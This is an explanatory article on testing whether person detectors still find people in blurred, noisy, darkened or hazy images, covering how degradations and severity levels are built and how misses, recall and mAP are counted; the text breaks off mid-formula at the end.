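# Testing whether vision models still detect people in degraded images

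## What does it mean to test a person detector by degrading its images?

A person detector is a computer vision model that takes an image and draws a box around each person it finds. Automated driving systems use these detectors to notice pedestrians, and emergency agencies have begun using them to search drone footage for missing people. Developers mostly test them on good photographs. In use, the camera may be shaking, out of focus, or surrounded by smoke, and a detector's score on good photographs doesn't show how many people it will miss in those conditions.

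Perturbation testing is an easy way to start checking whether a detector still finds people in degraded images. A tester takes photographs in which human annotators have already marked every person, damages copies of them, and runs the detector on both versions. If the detector finds someone in the original but misses the same person in the copy, the damage caused the miss, because nothing else changed.

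A perturbation is any deliberate change to a test image. A degradation is a perturbation, such as blur, haze, noise or darkness, that removes or hides visual information. Many papers use the term "corruption" instead. The clean image is the unperturbed photograph. Severity is the strength of the degradation, usually one of three to five fixed levels.

The same test would work on bicycles or traffic cones, but researchers usually pick people because a miss can kill someone. Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018), in *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, chose person detection as "a sample safety-critical application". A miss is also harder to notice than a box in the wrong place, which an operator can question. Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026), in *AegisBench*, a benchmark for search-and-rescue drones, point out that an operator who sees a frame without boxes can't tell whether the hillside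 is empty or the detector has failed.

### What the detector outputs, and when a box counts

For each object it finds, a detector returns a box, a class label such as "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. To grade a box, the tester compares it with the box that an annotator drew. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms*, by Padilla, Netto and da Silva, explains it in detail. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Testers commonly accept a box with an IoU of 0.5 or more. This threshold is fairly lenient, since a box of exactly the right size can sit a third of its width too far to one side and still pass.

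Vinaykumar and Kamasani's scoring program goes through the boxes from highest score to lowest and matches each to a labelled person who hasn't been matched yet. A second box on the same person counts as an error.

Detectors also produce boxes with very low scores, so someone has to choose a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. Different detectors score on different scales. Using clean images, Vinaykumar and Kamasani picked the threshold for each detector that best balanced missed people against false alarms, which was 0.30 for one detector and 0.99 for another. A box with a score of 0.9 would therefore count as a detection in the first system but not in the second.

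Suppose annotators have marked five people in a photograph. The detector returns six boxes on the clean version and fewer on a blurred copy, and the remaining boxes stay where they were.

| What the box covers | IoU with a label | Score, clean | Score, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0.82 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Person 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Signpost | 0 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Person 3 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
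| Shadow | 0 | 0.45 | no box |
| Person 4 | 0.55 | 0.30 | no box |
| Person 5 | – | no box | no box |

With the threshold at 0.5, four boxes remain on the clean image. Three are on people, and the one on the signpost is a false positive, a box where there is no person. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are right, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Recall is the share of labelled people that the detector finds, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60, and the miss rate is the other 0.40. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 restores the box on Person 4, which raises recall to 0.80, but it also adds a false positive on the shadow, and precision falls to 0.67.

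A detector gets no score for correctly leaving a spot empty because, as Padilla and colleagues note, an image contains infinitely many boxes that the detector should not draw.

Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off across all thresholds. To calculate it for the clean column, we start at the top score and record the precision each time the detector finds a new person. This gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, then 0 for Person 5, whom it never finds. The mean of those five values is 0.68. If precision rises again further down the list, the calculation uses the later, higher value. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes, so it equals AP for a detector that detects only people. A subscript, as in mAP₅₀, gives the IoU needed for a match, in per cent.

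An older way of computing AP, which samples the curve at eleven fixed recall levels, gives 0.71 for the same boxes. Padilla and colleagues complain that papers usually don't say which method they used, which makes small differences in published mAP hard to interpret.

In the blurred column, recall at the same 0.5 threshold drops from 0.60 to 0.40, and AP drops from 0.68 to 0.50. Person 3 is now missed because her box scores only 0.41, so a lower threshold would recover her. Person 4's box has disappeared from the output altogether. It is useful to report both numbers because recall at a fixed threshold describes the system as someone would run it, while AP helps show whether a lower threshold could have recovered the missed people.

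### The test, step by step

1. Run the detector on the clean images and keep every box and score. Persons 4 and 5 are already misses at this stage, and blur can't take the blame for them.
2. Make a degraded copy of each image. Blur directions and noise patterns often involve random choices, so a careful tester fixes the random seed and can regenerate exactly the same copies for the next detector.
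3. Run the same detector on the copies, with the same threshold. Vinaykumar and Kamasani insist on this because an operator commits to one threshold before a mission. Choosing a new one for every kind of weather would measure a best case that nobody has in the field.
4. Compare the two runs person by person. Totals can hide a lot: if blur loses one person and happens to push another just over the threshold, recall doesn't move at all. In the example, Person 2 still counts as found, but her score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.64, and slightly more blur might lose her too.
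5. Look at the failures. Perhaps they are all small figures, or people in dark clothing against trees. Some may be images in which the tester can't see anyone either.
6. Decide what to change. One option is to retrain. Pavlitskaya (2022), in *Is Neuron Coverage Needed To Make Person Detection More Robust*, altered pictures of crowds, counted an altered picture as a bug if performance on it fell significantly below the clean result, and then retrained the detector on an updated training set. The developer might instead add a thermal camera, or tell operators not to rely on the system in smoke.

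### Why the old labels still hold

The method takes little work because steps 2 to 4 need no new annotation. Blurring a photograph changes how a person looks but leaves her in the same place, so the annotator's box for the clean image is also the right answer for the blurred one.

Software engineers call this reasoning metamorphic testing. Checking a program normally requires someone to work out the correct output for every new input, which for photographs means drawing boxes by hand. A metamorphic test instead uses a rule that connects two inputs, such as the rule that blurring an image doesn't change the correct boxes. *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020) describes reusing annotations in this way as existing practice. *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) pastes an extra object into a picture and requires every other detection to stay the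 same. That test compares the detector's outputs only with each other, so it needs no labels but can't show whether the first output was right.

How a detector's output should respond depends on how the image was changed, a distinction Hu, Salay and colleagues make in *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*. Adding noise should leave the detector's boxes unchanged, while shifting the image sideways should shift them by the same amount. Some degradations fall slightly in between. For example, the simulated floodwater in *AegisBench* ripples the image, but by at most about 1.4 pixels in a frame 4,000 pixels wide, which is far too little to affect whether boxes match.

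Reusing labels also avoids a problem that Hu and colleagues raise, the lack of an agreed definition of "pedestrian". Whatever the annotators decided about the man on the scooter applies equally to both versions of the image.

### When there is nothing left to find

If an image is darkened enough, every pixel is black. The label is still true, because the person was there when the camera took the photograph, but no detector could find her, and it makes little sense to blame the model. Hu and colleagues set the limit at human performance, so a miss counts as the detector's failure only if people can still detect the object at that level of noise.

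This limit is hard to place in practice, and the most direct method is to ask people. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) uses a classifier to judge whether an altered image is still a legitimate version of the original, and asks a human only when the classifier is unsure. People do very well on large, centred objects. Dodge and Karam (2016), in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks*, added so much noise that the networks' average accuracy fell below 20%, and report that human observers could still easily recognise the pictures.

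A second detector can also provide evidence, because any people it finds that the first one missed must still be detectable in the degraded images. At the mildest of the three darkness levels in *AegisBench*, one detector found nobody in a set of high-altitude photographs, while another found 45% of the people in the same images.

Retraining gives similar evidence. *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) reports that heavy blur lowered a network's accuracy from 91% to 61%, counting an answer as correct if the right name was among its top five guesses. After a short round of extra training on a mix of sharp and blurred images, the network scored 87% on the same heavy blur. The blurred images therefore still contained most of the information the network needed, but it hadn't learned to use that information before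 the extra training.

None of this necessarily applies to a tiny figure seen from a drone. The strongest motion blur in *AegisBench* smears each point over 100 pixels in the largest frames, where most people occupy an area smaller than 96 by 96 pixels. The detectors found practically no one, but a human searcher might well have done no better, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of the model. It is still useful to the drone's operator, because it shows that the camera and the model together can't detect people under that much blur.

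### How this differs from an adversarial attack

In a degradation test, the tester chooses, independently of the model, a change to the image that a lens, the weather or a poor video link could produce. An adversarial attack instead uses a change computed to make a particular model fail, often one too small for a person to see.

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, write the difference as two quantities. Take a model $f$ that names the object in an image $x$, where $y$ is the correct name. Corruption robustness is an average over a set $C$ of ordinary corruptions:

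$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

Adversarial robustness is the worst result that an attacker can force by adding some change $\delta$ to the pixels, as long as the change stays within a small budget $b$:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

For a person detector, the criterion is "finds the person" instead of "gives the right name". The first quantity uses the same corruptions for every model, so one set of degraded photographs is enough to compare any number of detectors. In the second, the attacker tailors $\delta$ to each model.

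Dodge and Karam chose ordinary damage because, they argued, a camera is unlikely ever to encounter carefully optimised noise and much more likely to deliver images with faults from capture, transmission or storage. Pezzementi and colleagues found that ordinary changes can make performance collapse even when they are barely perceptible.

A detector that passes one kind of test may still fail the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites earlier proof that a network can withstand random noise and remain open to attack, so a good result under blur and haze doesn't show that the detector will find someone who is trying to hide from it.

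The boundary is less clear when testers deliberately look for failures. Pavlitskaya's method searches altered images for ones that make the detector fail, which is a sensible way to find bugs. But the failure rate among the images it collects is not the rate to expect on an ordinary foggy day.

### Where the method came from

The method began with image classifiers, which name the main object in a picture without locating it. In 2016 Dodge and Karam tested four of them on 10,000 photographs with five kinds of damage and found them sensitive to blur and noise, but fairly robust to compression and low contrast. In one example, a slightly blurred Persian cat was classified as a toy poodle. The same year, Vasiljevic and colleagues suggested that this sensitivity probably arose because researchers both trained and tested models on standard image collections from photo-sharing sites, where users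 upload the pictures that turned out well. Pezzementi and colleagues, a Carnegie Mellon group, applied the approach to person detectors in 2018. A year later Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, a fixed set of corruptions for classifiers, and *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to object detectors, including ones for street scenes.

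## How are images blurred, hazed or darkened, and how is the strength set?

A digital image is a grid of numbers, and it is degraded by doing arithmetic on those numbers. Some methods model what a lens or sensor does, while others only produce a similar-looking image. In the formulas below, $J$ is the clean image, $I$ is the degraded one, $x$ is a pixel's position, and brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

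### Blur

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$I(x)=\sum_u k(u)\,J(x-u),\qquad \sum_u k(u)=1$$

The kernel $k$ gives the weight for each offset $u$. The common blurs differ only in their kernels:

- Gaussian blur uses weights that fall off smoothly with distance, $k(u)\propto e^{-|u|^2/2\sigma^2}$. A larger $\sigma$ means a wider blur. It is easy to compute but doesn't correspond closely to any particular camera fault.
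- Defocus blur uses a disc, because a lens that is out of focus spreads each point of light into one. Every pixel within radius $r$ gets the weight $1/\pi r^2$, and the rest get zero.
- Motion blur uses a line. A camera that moves while its shutter is open smears each point along its path, so the $L$ pixels on the line get a weight of $1/L$ each.

We can model a person as a bright vertical stripe $w$ pixels wide on a dark background, and smear the image sideways over $L$ pixels. If $L$ is smaller than $w$, the middle of the stripe keeps its full brightness and only the edges soften. Once $L$ exceeds $w$, every average includes some background, and the contrast is at most $w/L$ of what it was. For example, a stripe 30 pixels wide smeared over 60 pixels keeps half its contrast. The direction matters too, because smearing the stripe vertically would do much less damage. Vinaykumar and Kamasani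 choose a random direction for each image.

### Noise and compression

Light arrives as individual photons, and the number that reach a pixel varies randomly. If a pixel collects $N$ photons on average, the standard deviation is $\sqrt N$, so the relative error is $1/\sqrt N$. That is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. This is shot noise. The camera's electronics add read noise, which is about the same size however much light there is. A simple simulation includes both:

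$$I=\frac{\text{Poisson}(N J)}{N}+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Here $N$ is the number of photons that a white pixel collects. Other kinds of noise simulate specific faults. Impulse noise gives scattered pixels completely wrong values, as bit errors do. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for models that count people in crowds, includes stuck pixels and faint stripes along the sensor's columns.

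JPEG compression cuts the image into small blocks and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns. It then rounds the strength $q$ of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a step $Q$, so that $q'=Q\cdot\text{round}(q/Q)$. A large step removes the faint, fine patterns first, and a distant person may appear only in those patterns. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved their test images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so even their "Gaussian noise" images contain a little compression damage.

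Cars and drones usually record video, which is compressed differently from still images. In *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022) imitate video compression using a single photograph. They simulate a short camera movement through the scene, compress the resulting clip with the H.265 video format, and keep one frame.

### Darkness

The obvious way to darken an image is to multiply every pixel by a small number, but this gives the wrong result. Stored pixel values aren't proportional to light, because cameras encode brightness on a curve that gives more of the available values to dark tones. Vinaykumar and Kamasani therefore undo the curve, reduce the light, add noise and apply the curve again. For a stored value $V$ and a gain $g$, leaving out a slight blue tint for twilight:

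$$V'=\left(g\,V^{2.2}+\text{shot noise}+\text{read noise}\right)^{1/2.2}$$

Their three levels use gains of 0.33, 0.13 and 0.045, which darken the image by 1.60, 2.94 and 4.47 stops. In photography, one stop is a halving of the light.

A mid-grey pixel with a stored value of 0.5 has a linear brightness of $0.5^{2.2}$, or about 0.218. The strongest darkening level multiplies that by 0.045, giving 0.0098, which the curve converts back to a stored value of 0.12. Multiplying the stored value directly by 0.045 would have given 0.02, darkening the pixel by nearly 10 stops instead of 4.5.

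The read noise setting also rises as the light is reduced. At the mildest level, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.010, about a seventh of the grey pixel's remaining signal. At the strongest, it is 0.028, nearly three times the signal remaining at that level, if noise and signal are on the same 0-to-1 scale. Vinaykumar and Kamasani describe the strongest level as "a dim dusk exposure, not darkness", which fairly describes the light, but a missed detection there could be due as much to noise as to darkness. They list separating the two effects as an open question.

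### Haze

The particles in haze, fog and smoke scatter light in all directions, which reduces contrast.

The particles have two effects. They deflect some of the light travelling from a person to the camera, and they deflect daylight from elsewhere into the camera. For the first effect, imagine a layer of fog of small thickness $\Delta s$ that removes a fraction $\beta\,\Delta s$ of the light passing through it. Over a distance $d$ there are $d/\Delta s$ such layers, and as the layers get thinner, the share of light that survives them all approaches

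$$t=e^{-\beta d}$$

This share is the transmission, and $\beta$, in units of "per metre", describes how thick the fog is.

For the second effect, let $A$ be the brightness of the fog itself, or airlight. A thin layer at distance $s$ from the camera adds light of $A\beta\,ds$, of which a share $e^{-\beta s}$ reaches the camera. Adding up all the layers between the camera and the person gives

$$\int_0^d A\beta e^{-\beta s}\,ds=A\left(1-e^{-\beta d}\right)=A(1-t)$$

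The camera receives the sum of the two:

$$I=Jt+A(1-t)$$

Two neighbouring pixels at the same distance have the same airlight, which cancels when we subtract one pixel from the other, leaving $I_1-I_2=t\,(J_1-J_2)$. So $t$ is the share of the contrast that remains.

Suppose a person in a dark coat (brightness 0.2) stands in front of a wall (0.6) in fog with $\beta=0.03$ per metre. Let $A$ be 0.9, which is within the range of 0.7 to 1 that *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025) describes as typical for synthetic fog.

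| Distance | Transmission $t$ | Coat | Wall | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 20 m | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| 50 m | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.09 |
| 100 m | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.02 |

A uniform haze filter applies one value of $t$ to the whole image, regardless of distance. If the tester sets it to 0.55, a person at 20 m has the right contrast, but anyone at 50 m keeps about two and a half times as much as they should. Someone at 10 m, where the true value is 0.74, loses too much contrast. The test therefore makes nearby people too hard to detect and distant people too easy, so a detector could pass it and still miss everyone at the far end of the street in real fog of that density.

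Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which $t$ falls to 0.05. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) uses this definition to calculate visibility as $2.996/\beta$, so the fog in the example has a visibility of 100 m. The widely used Foggy Cityscapes dataset adds milder synthetic fog to German street scenes. Michaelis and colleagues give its fog levels as $\beta$ = 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02. *SynFog* (2024), another synthetic fog dataset, uses the same values and gives the corresponding visibilities as 600, 300 and 150 m.

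The model assumes that the airlight is the same everywhere and that the fog is equally thick throughout. The first assumption generally holds only by day, since street lamps and headlights make fog glow unevenly at night.

### Where the distances come from

An ordinary photograph doesn't record distance, and some test suites add haze without it. Hendrycks and Dietterich draw a random cloud pattern over the image, different for each photograph. Vinaykumar and Kamasani use the scattering formula with a transmission that varies randomly around a fixed average (0.70, 0.45 and 0.25 for the three levels of smoke). Ignoring distance seems a reasonable shortcut for a drone looking straight down from high up, since everyone below is at nearly the same distance. It is less convincing for a camera looking towards the horizon.

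Stereo cameras can supply the missing distances. Two cameras side by side see the same object at slightly different positions, and the shift is larger for nearby objects:

$$d=\frac{fB}{\delta}$$

Here $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $B$ is the gap between the cameras in metres, and $\delta$ is the shift in pixels. With $f=1000$ and $B=0.5$, a person 10 m away shifts by 50 pixels and a person 50 m away by 10. A one-pixel error in the shift changes the first estimated distance by about 20 cm and the second by roughly 5 m.

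Pezzementi and colleagues used stereo data to simulate haze and defocus in tests of person detectors. They also report that, in some cases, they could predict without stereo data how well a detector would withstand these effects, which could help testers who have only single photographs.

Errors in the distance data cause errors in the simulated fog. *SynFog* describes holes and sudden jumps in the fog where the depth map was poor. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, leaves gaps between its measurements. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) reports that a model for filling those gaps made errors beyond the sensor's range, especially in the sky. These errors can leave the background clear behind a foggy foreground. The study switched to Depth Pro, a model that estimates depth from one photograph.

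A smaller source of error is that depth maps usually measure depth along the camera's axis, whereas fog acts along the light's actual path. For a person 30 degrees to the side, that path is about 15% longer than the measured depth. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* converts depth to distance before adding any fog.

Defocus needs depth for a different reason: a lens can focus at only one distance at a time. To a good approximation, the width of the blur disc is proportional to

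$$\left|\frac{1}{d_f}-\frac{1}{d}\right|$$

where $d_f$ is the distance in focus. With the lens focused at 5 m, a person at 50 m gets a disc 1.8 times as wide as a person at 10 m. She also appears a fifth as tall, so relative to her size the blur is nine times as strong. A uniform disc blur misses this completely. In *CrowdCC*, defocus of the far part of the scene was the degradation whose effect on crowd counts grew most steeply with severity.

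Kar and colleagues built 3D Common Corruptions, a set of 20 image changes, most of which need only a photograph and a depth map. For defocus, they slice the scene into layers by depth, blur each layer by the appropriate amount and blend the layers back together. For motion blur, they turn the image into a cloud of points in space, move a virtual camera through it, fill in whatever the original photograph couldn't see, and combine the resulting views. Nearby objects then smear more than distant ones, as they do from a moving car. (When a camera merely rotates a little, near and far objects smear about equally, and the simple line kernel is adequate.)

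Where no depth map exists, a model called MiDaS can estimate one. This made it possible to degrade photographs from ImageNet and COCO, two standard image collections without 3D information. But fog with a visibility of exactly 100 m requires distances in metres, so a map that only ranks objects from near to far isn't enough. The extra computing time is modest, at 0.87 seconds for a batch of 128 small images, compared with 0.54 for a flat defocus blur. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) has since tested 61 object detectors on eight of these changes, including 3D fog and near and far focus.

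### Choosing the levels

ImageNet-C set the usual pattern in 2019, with 15 degradations at five levels each, which makes 75 versions of every photograph:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG

Hendrycks and Dietterich say the strength ranges "from negligible to pulverizing". They supplied four more types, including Gaussian blur, so that researchers could use these during development and keep the main 15 for the final test.

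However, level 3 doesn't mean the same strength across degradations or test suites. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) compares two suites and finds that the one from robustness research generally reduces detector performance more than the one from image-quality research. The robustness suite's designers wanted to disrupt the structures that a model relies on, while the image-quality suite's designers wanted plausible variations in quality.

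Kar and colleagues matched their severity levels to those of ImageNet-C using structural similarity (SSIM), a score that compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of two images. For example, they adjusted their motion blur until its average SSIM at each level equalled that of the ImageNet-C version. The two sets of images are therefore blurred differently but degraded by about the same amount, as measured by SSIM.

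Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) specify a measurable statistic for each degradation and the direction it should move. Their software applies all three levels to the same 20 photographs and checks that its average moves in that direction each time.

| Degradation | Statistic | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | Mean brightness | 0.2355 | 0.1533 | 0.1175 |
| Smoke | Contrast | 0.1170 | 0.0776 | 0.0475 |
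| Motion blur | Edge strength | 0.0764 | 0.0572 | 0.0472 |
| Standing water | Share of image covered | 0.0830 | 0.2235 | 0.3921 |

Contrast here is RMS contrast, the standard deviation of pixel brightness. Eight of the nine degradations passed. Rain did not, because its streaks add edges while the accompanying veil of blur removes them, so edge strength can rise or fall. Rain strength is therefore defined by the settings themselves, such as 120, 350 and 800 streaks per million pixels.

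I think of this check as a modest but useful one.

The levels are guaranteed to be in order of strength, but not necessarily evenly spaced. Between levels 1 and 3 of low light, the simulated light falls about sevenfold while mean brightness only halves. The order holds for the average over the 20 photographs, so a single image may not follow it. Different degradations are also not comparable at the same level. Smoke and dust reach almost the same contrast at level 3, yet one detector found 39% of people in the smoke and 6% in the dust.

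Physical units are easier to interpret. The authors give the haze levels as optical depth, which is $\beta d$, or $-\ln t$. Their strongest smoke has an optical depth of 1.39, the same as fog with $\beta=0.03$ at a distance of 46 m. They chose the levels to run from mild to severe and didn't fit them to measurements from real fires or storms, so a tester still has to work out which level resembles the conditions she cares about.

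### The same blur on a different-sized person

The strength of a blur depends on what we compare its length in pixels with. Vinaykumar and Kamasani scale the length to the frame. Their strongest motion blur is 2.5% of the image's longer side, which is 100 pixels on a 4,000-pixel frame and 16 pixels on a 640-pixel frame.

Most people in both sets of images, however, are about 32 to 96 pixels across (taking the square root of the box area).

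| Frame width | Blur length | Against a 96-pixel person | Against a 32-pixel person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 pixels | 100 pixels | 1.0 body sizes | 3.1 body sizes |
| 640 pixels | 16 pixels | 0.17 body sizes | 0.5 body sizes |

By the stripe calculation above, a person 32 pixels wide keeps at most about a third of their contrast under the long blur, but the middle of the figure keeps all of it under the short one. The two tests have the same name and level but are very different tasks, so a difference in their results is weak evidence that one dataset or altitude is harder. Vinaykumar and Kamasani make this point too, and recommend reporting the image size and typical person size with any result for blur or rain.

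Scaling blur to the frame is still a sensible way to test what a given shake does to a given camera. If two cameras have the same field of view, a shake of half a degree sweeps across the same fraction of the frame in both, whatever their resolution. But to test whether a detector can cope with people smeared over half their width, the tester should scale the blur to the people. *CrowdCC* similarly sets loss of resolution relative to the spacing between people in the crowd.

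If the tester adds noise to a large image and the detector then shrinks it to half its width and height, each new pixel averages about four old ones and the noise falls by about half. A noise setting therefore means little unless the tester also gives the resolution at which she applied it.

### Several degradations at once

Most test suites, including *AegisBench*, apply one degradation at a time. Images of a real flood at night combine several, because the scene is dark, wet and hazy, and the drone taking them is probably shaking.

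Testing haze and darkness separately can miss failures. Suppose a person's contrast with the background is ten times the noise, and the detector needs a ratio of at least 1. Haze with a transmission of 0.22 lowers the ratio to 2.2, and darkness that divides it by five lowers it to 2, so the detector passes both tests. But it fails when haze and darkness are combined, because the ratio drops to 0.44.

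The order of operations matters too. Light passes through the haze, then the lens, then the sensor, and compression comes last. If a tester adds noise before blurring, the blur will smooth most of the noise away.

The main obstacle is the number of combinations. Three degradations with six settings each (none, plus five levels) give $6^3=216$ tests, and a fourth raises the total to 1,296. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) run only the tests with one or two degradations and predict the results of the rest. For three degradations, they run 15 tests with one degradation and 75 with two, and predict the results of the 125 with all three.

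Because changes often interact, the tool predicts their combined effect by training a random forest of 100 decision trees on the results of the single and paired tests. If the changes acted independently, multiplying the separate scores would be enough, so a model that stays correct on 90%, 80% and 70% of images under three separate changes would score $0.9\times0.8\times0.7$, or about 50%, under all three. Each training example for the forest consists of the levels applied to one image and whether the model got it right. Once the forest is trained, the user can ask for the expected score over a range of combinations, such as all those with blur above level 2. To save time, the tool runs each test in batches of 100 images and stops once the score settles.

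Arif and colleagues checked the predictions by running every combination on five tasks, one of which used the YOLOv11 detector on 1,000 urban driving images. They report an overall error below 7% and 60–80% fewer model runs. For the driving task, the number of runs fell from 216,000 to about 58,000. But the predictions were weakest in the region that matters most to a safety tester, where all three changes were at level 3 or above. The tool had run no tests there, and the error reached 0.109 on one of the tasks.

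This method is promising for person detectors, but there is little evidence yet on how well it works for them. The driving test combined shifts, scaling, contrast and brightness, but not haze, blur or noise. Its score is the share of inputs the model gets right, which suits a classifier better than a detector that may find three people out of five, so a tester would need to predict recall instead. The method can also go wrong when three changes interact in a way that doesn't show up in any pair. The paper suggests testing a few combinations of three if that seems likely.

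Combining degradations also makes it easier to produce images that no camera would ever record, and adding up the severity levels doesn't identify them. Arif and colleagues compared two driving images whose levels each added up to 10, and judged one plausible and the other probably not. They suggest filtering by a measure of how much the altered images differ from the originals, but they also found two images with the same score, only one of which was recognisable, so someone still has to check the images by eye.

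## How is a failure counted, and what does a failure rate mean?

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 labelled people. A detector finds 890 of them in the clean images and 480 in blurred copies, so its miss rate rises from 11% to 52%. Following each person from one version to the other gives a fuller picture:

| | Found in blurred copy | Missed in blurred copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in clean image | 470 | 420 | 890 |
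| Missed in clean image | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Total | 480 | 520 | 1,000 |

The detector misses 420 people in the blurred images whom it found in the clean ones, and finds 10 whom it had missed. The totals alone would fit anything from 410 lost and none gained to 520 lost and 110 gained. In the second case the detector would be erratic as well as weak under blur, since it would find every person it had missed in the clean images. With the paired count, the tester also knows which 420 people to look at.

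Detectors usually find few people in degraded images that they missed in the clean versions. In Vinaykumar and Kamasani's mildest darkness test on lower-altitude footage, one detector found 202 people, all of whom it had also found in the clean images.

Pairing matters most when the drop is small. Say a very slight blur lowers the number found from 890 to 870, with 25 people lost and 5 gained. If we treat the two results as separate samples of 1,000 people, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, and a drop of 2 points could easily be luck. With $b$ people lost and $c$ gained out of $n$, the paired standard error is

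$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

which comes to 0.54 points here. The same drop is now 3.7 standard errors, far too large to put down to chance, at least if the people are independent of one another.

Counting failures by image instead of by person can give a very different failure rate. Under Pavlitskaya's criterion, an altered image is a failure if the model performs significantly worse on it than on the original. A photograph in which blur makes the model miss twenty people is therefore one failure, and a crowd scene in which it makes the model miss one person out of thirty may not count as a failure.

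### Lost, or just badly boxed?

Some of the 420 may still have a box. If camera shake smears a person sideways by her own width, the smear is twice as wide as she is, and a box drawn tightly around it has an IoU of only 0.5 with the annotator's box. With a slightly longer smear, the IoU falls below the usual threshold, and the scoring program records a miss and a false positive even though the detector reported someone in the right place.

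Scoring the same boxes again with a looser overlap rule shows how often this happens. In *Comparing Apples and Oranges*, a study of person detection in orchards, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2017) averaged their results over IoU thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7. They suggest that 0.3 may be enough for a machine that only needs to know someone is there, while one that interacts with people may need 0.7.

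Vinaykumar and Kamasani check whether boxes drift by comparing the detector's boxes in the clean and degraded images for each person it found in both. They find that the two boxes mostly stay close together and conclude that detections usually disappear rather than drift. But a box that drifts too far fails the 0.5 IoU test and counts as a miss, so the comparison leaves out the worst drift. Repeating it with an IoU threshold of 0.3 would be more convincing.

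### Relative drop

Vinaykumar and Kamasani report most losses as a share of the clean result, because their two datasets aren't equally difficult to begin with:

$$\text{relative drop}=\frac{\text{clean recall}-\text{degraded recall}}{\text{clean recall}}=\frac{0.89-0.48}{0.89}=46\%$$

The paired loss, 420 out of 890, is 47%. The two differ only because the relative drop subtracts the 10 people gained.

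A relative drop in recall can be very different from the corresponding relative rise in misses. In this example the detector finds 46% fewer people and misses 4.7 times as many. The two changes differ by a much larger factor for a better detector. If it finds 980 of 1,000 people instead of 990, recall drops by only 1% but the number missed doubles. Readers need to know which of the two a percentage measures, and ideally should have the counts.

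### Why the threshold stays fixed

All of these counts depend on the confidence threshold. A tester should choose it on validation data, a separate set of clean images, because a threshold tuned to the test images would give better results on them than on other images. The threshold must then stay the same throughout testing. If the tester lowered it for the blurred copies, the detector might find 650 people instead of 480, but the increase would reflect the lower threshold more than the detector's ability. The ranking of two detectors could also reverse because the tester adjusted one threshold more than the other.

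A fixed threshold can exaggerate a failure, however, if many correct boxes end up just under it. This is why Vinaykumar and Kamasani report mAP₅₀ beside recall. These are their results for one detector, RT-DETR, on the same high-altitude photographs:

| Condition | Recall at the fixed threshold | mAP₅₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.792 | 0.835 |
| Rain, level 2 | 0.217 | 0.497 |
| Low light, level 1 | 0.000 | 0.001 |

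Average precision can't be higher than the detector's best recall at any threshold, because it adds up precision over the recall levels the detector reaches, and precision never exceeds 1. So at some threshold RT-DETR must find about half the people or more in the rain, compared with 22% at the fixed threshold. The table doesn't show how many false positives it would also produce at that lower threshold.

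In low light, moving the threshold wouldn't help. Vinaykumar and Kamasani conclude that the detections are absent. That is the most likely explanation, but an mAP₅₀ near zero doesn't prove it. A detector that put a box on everyone but ranked those boxes below thousands of false ones would also score close to zero, and an operator could do little with its output either.

Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. On the lower-altitude footage, strong glare reduced another detector's recall from 0.88 to 0.63 and raised its false positives from 33 to 655. Its precision fell from 0.97 to 0.51, so about half of its boxes had nobody in them.

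mAP tends to fall as a test set grows, which can distort comparisons between different sets of photographs. Michaelis and colleagues therefore used 725 images of each kind when they compared real clear, rainy and snowy scenes. Degraded copies avoid the problem because there is exactly one for every original.

### How many false alarms would it take to keep her?

In their 2018 robustness tests, Pezzementi and colleagues also measured what it would cost to keep detecting one particular person. They take the score of the box on that person, imagine setting the threshold exactly there, and work out how many false positives per image the detector would then produce on average:

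$$R(p)=\frac{\text{false positives scoring at least } s_p}{\text{number of images}}$$

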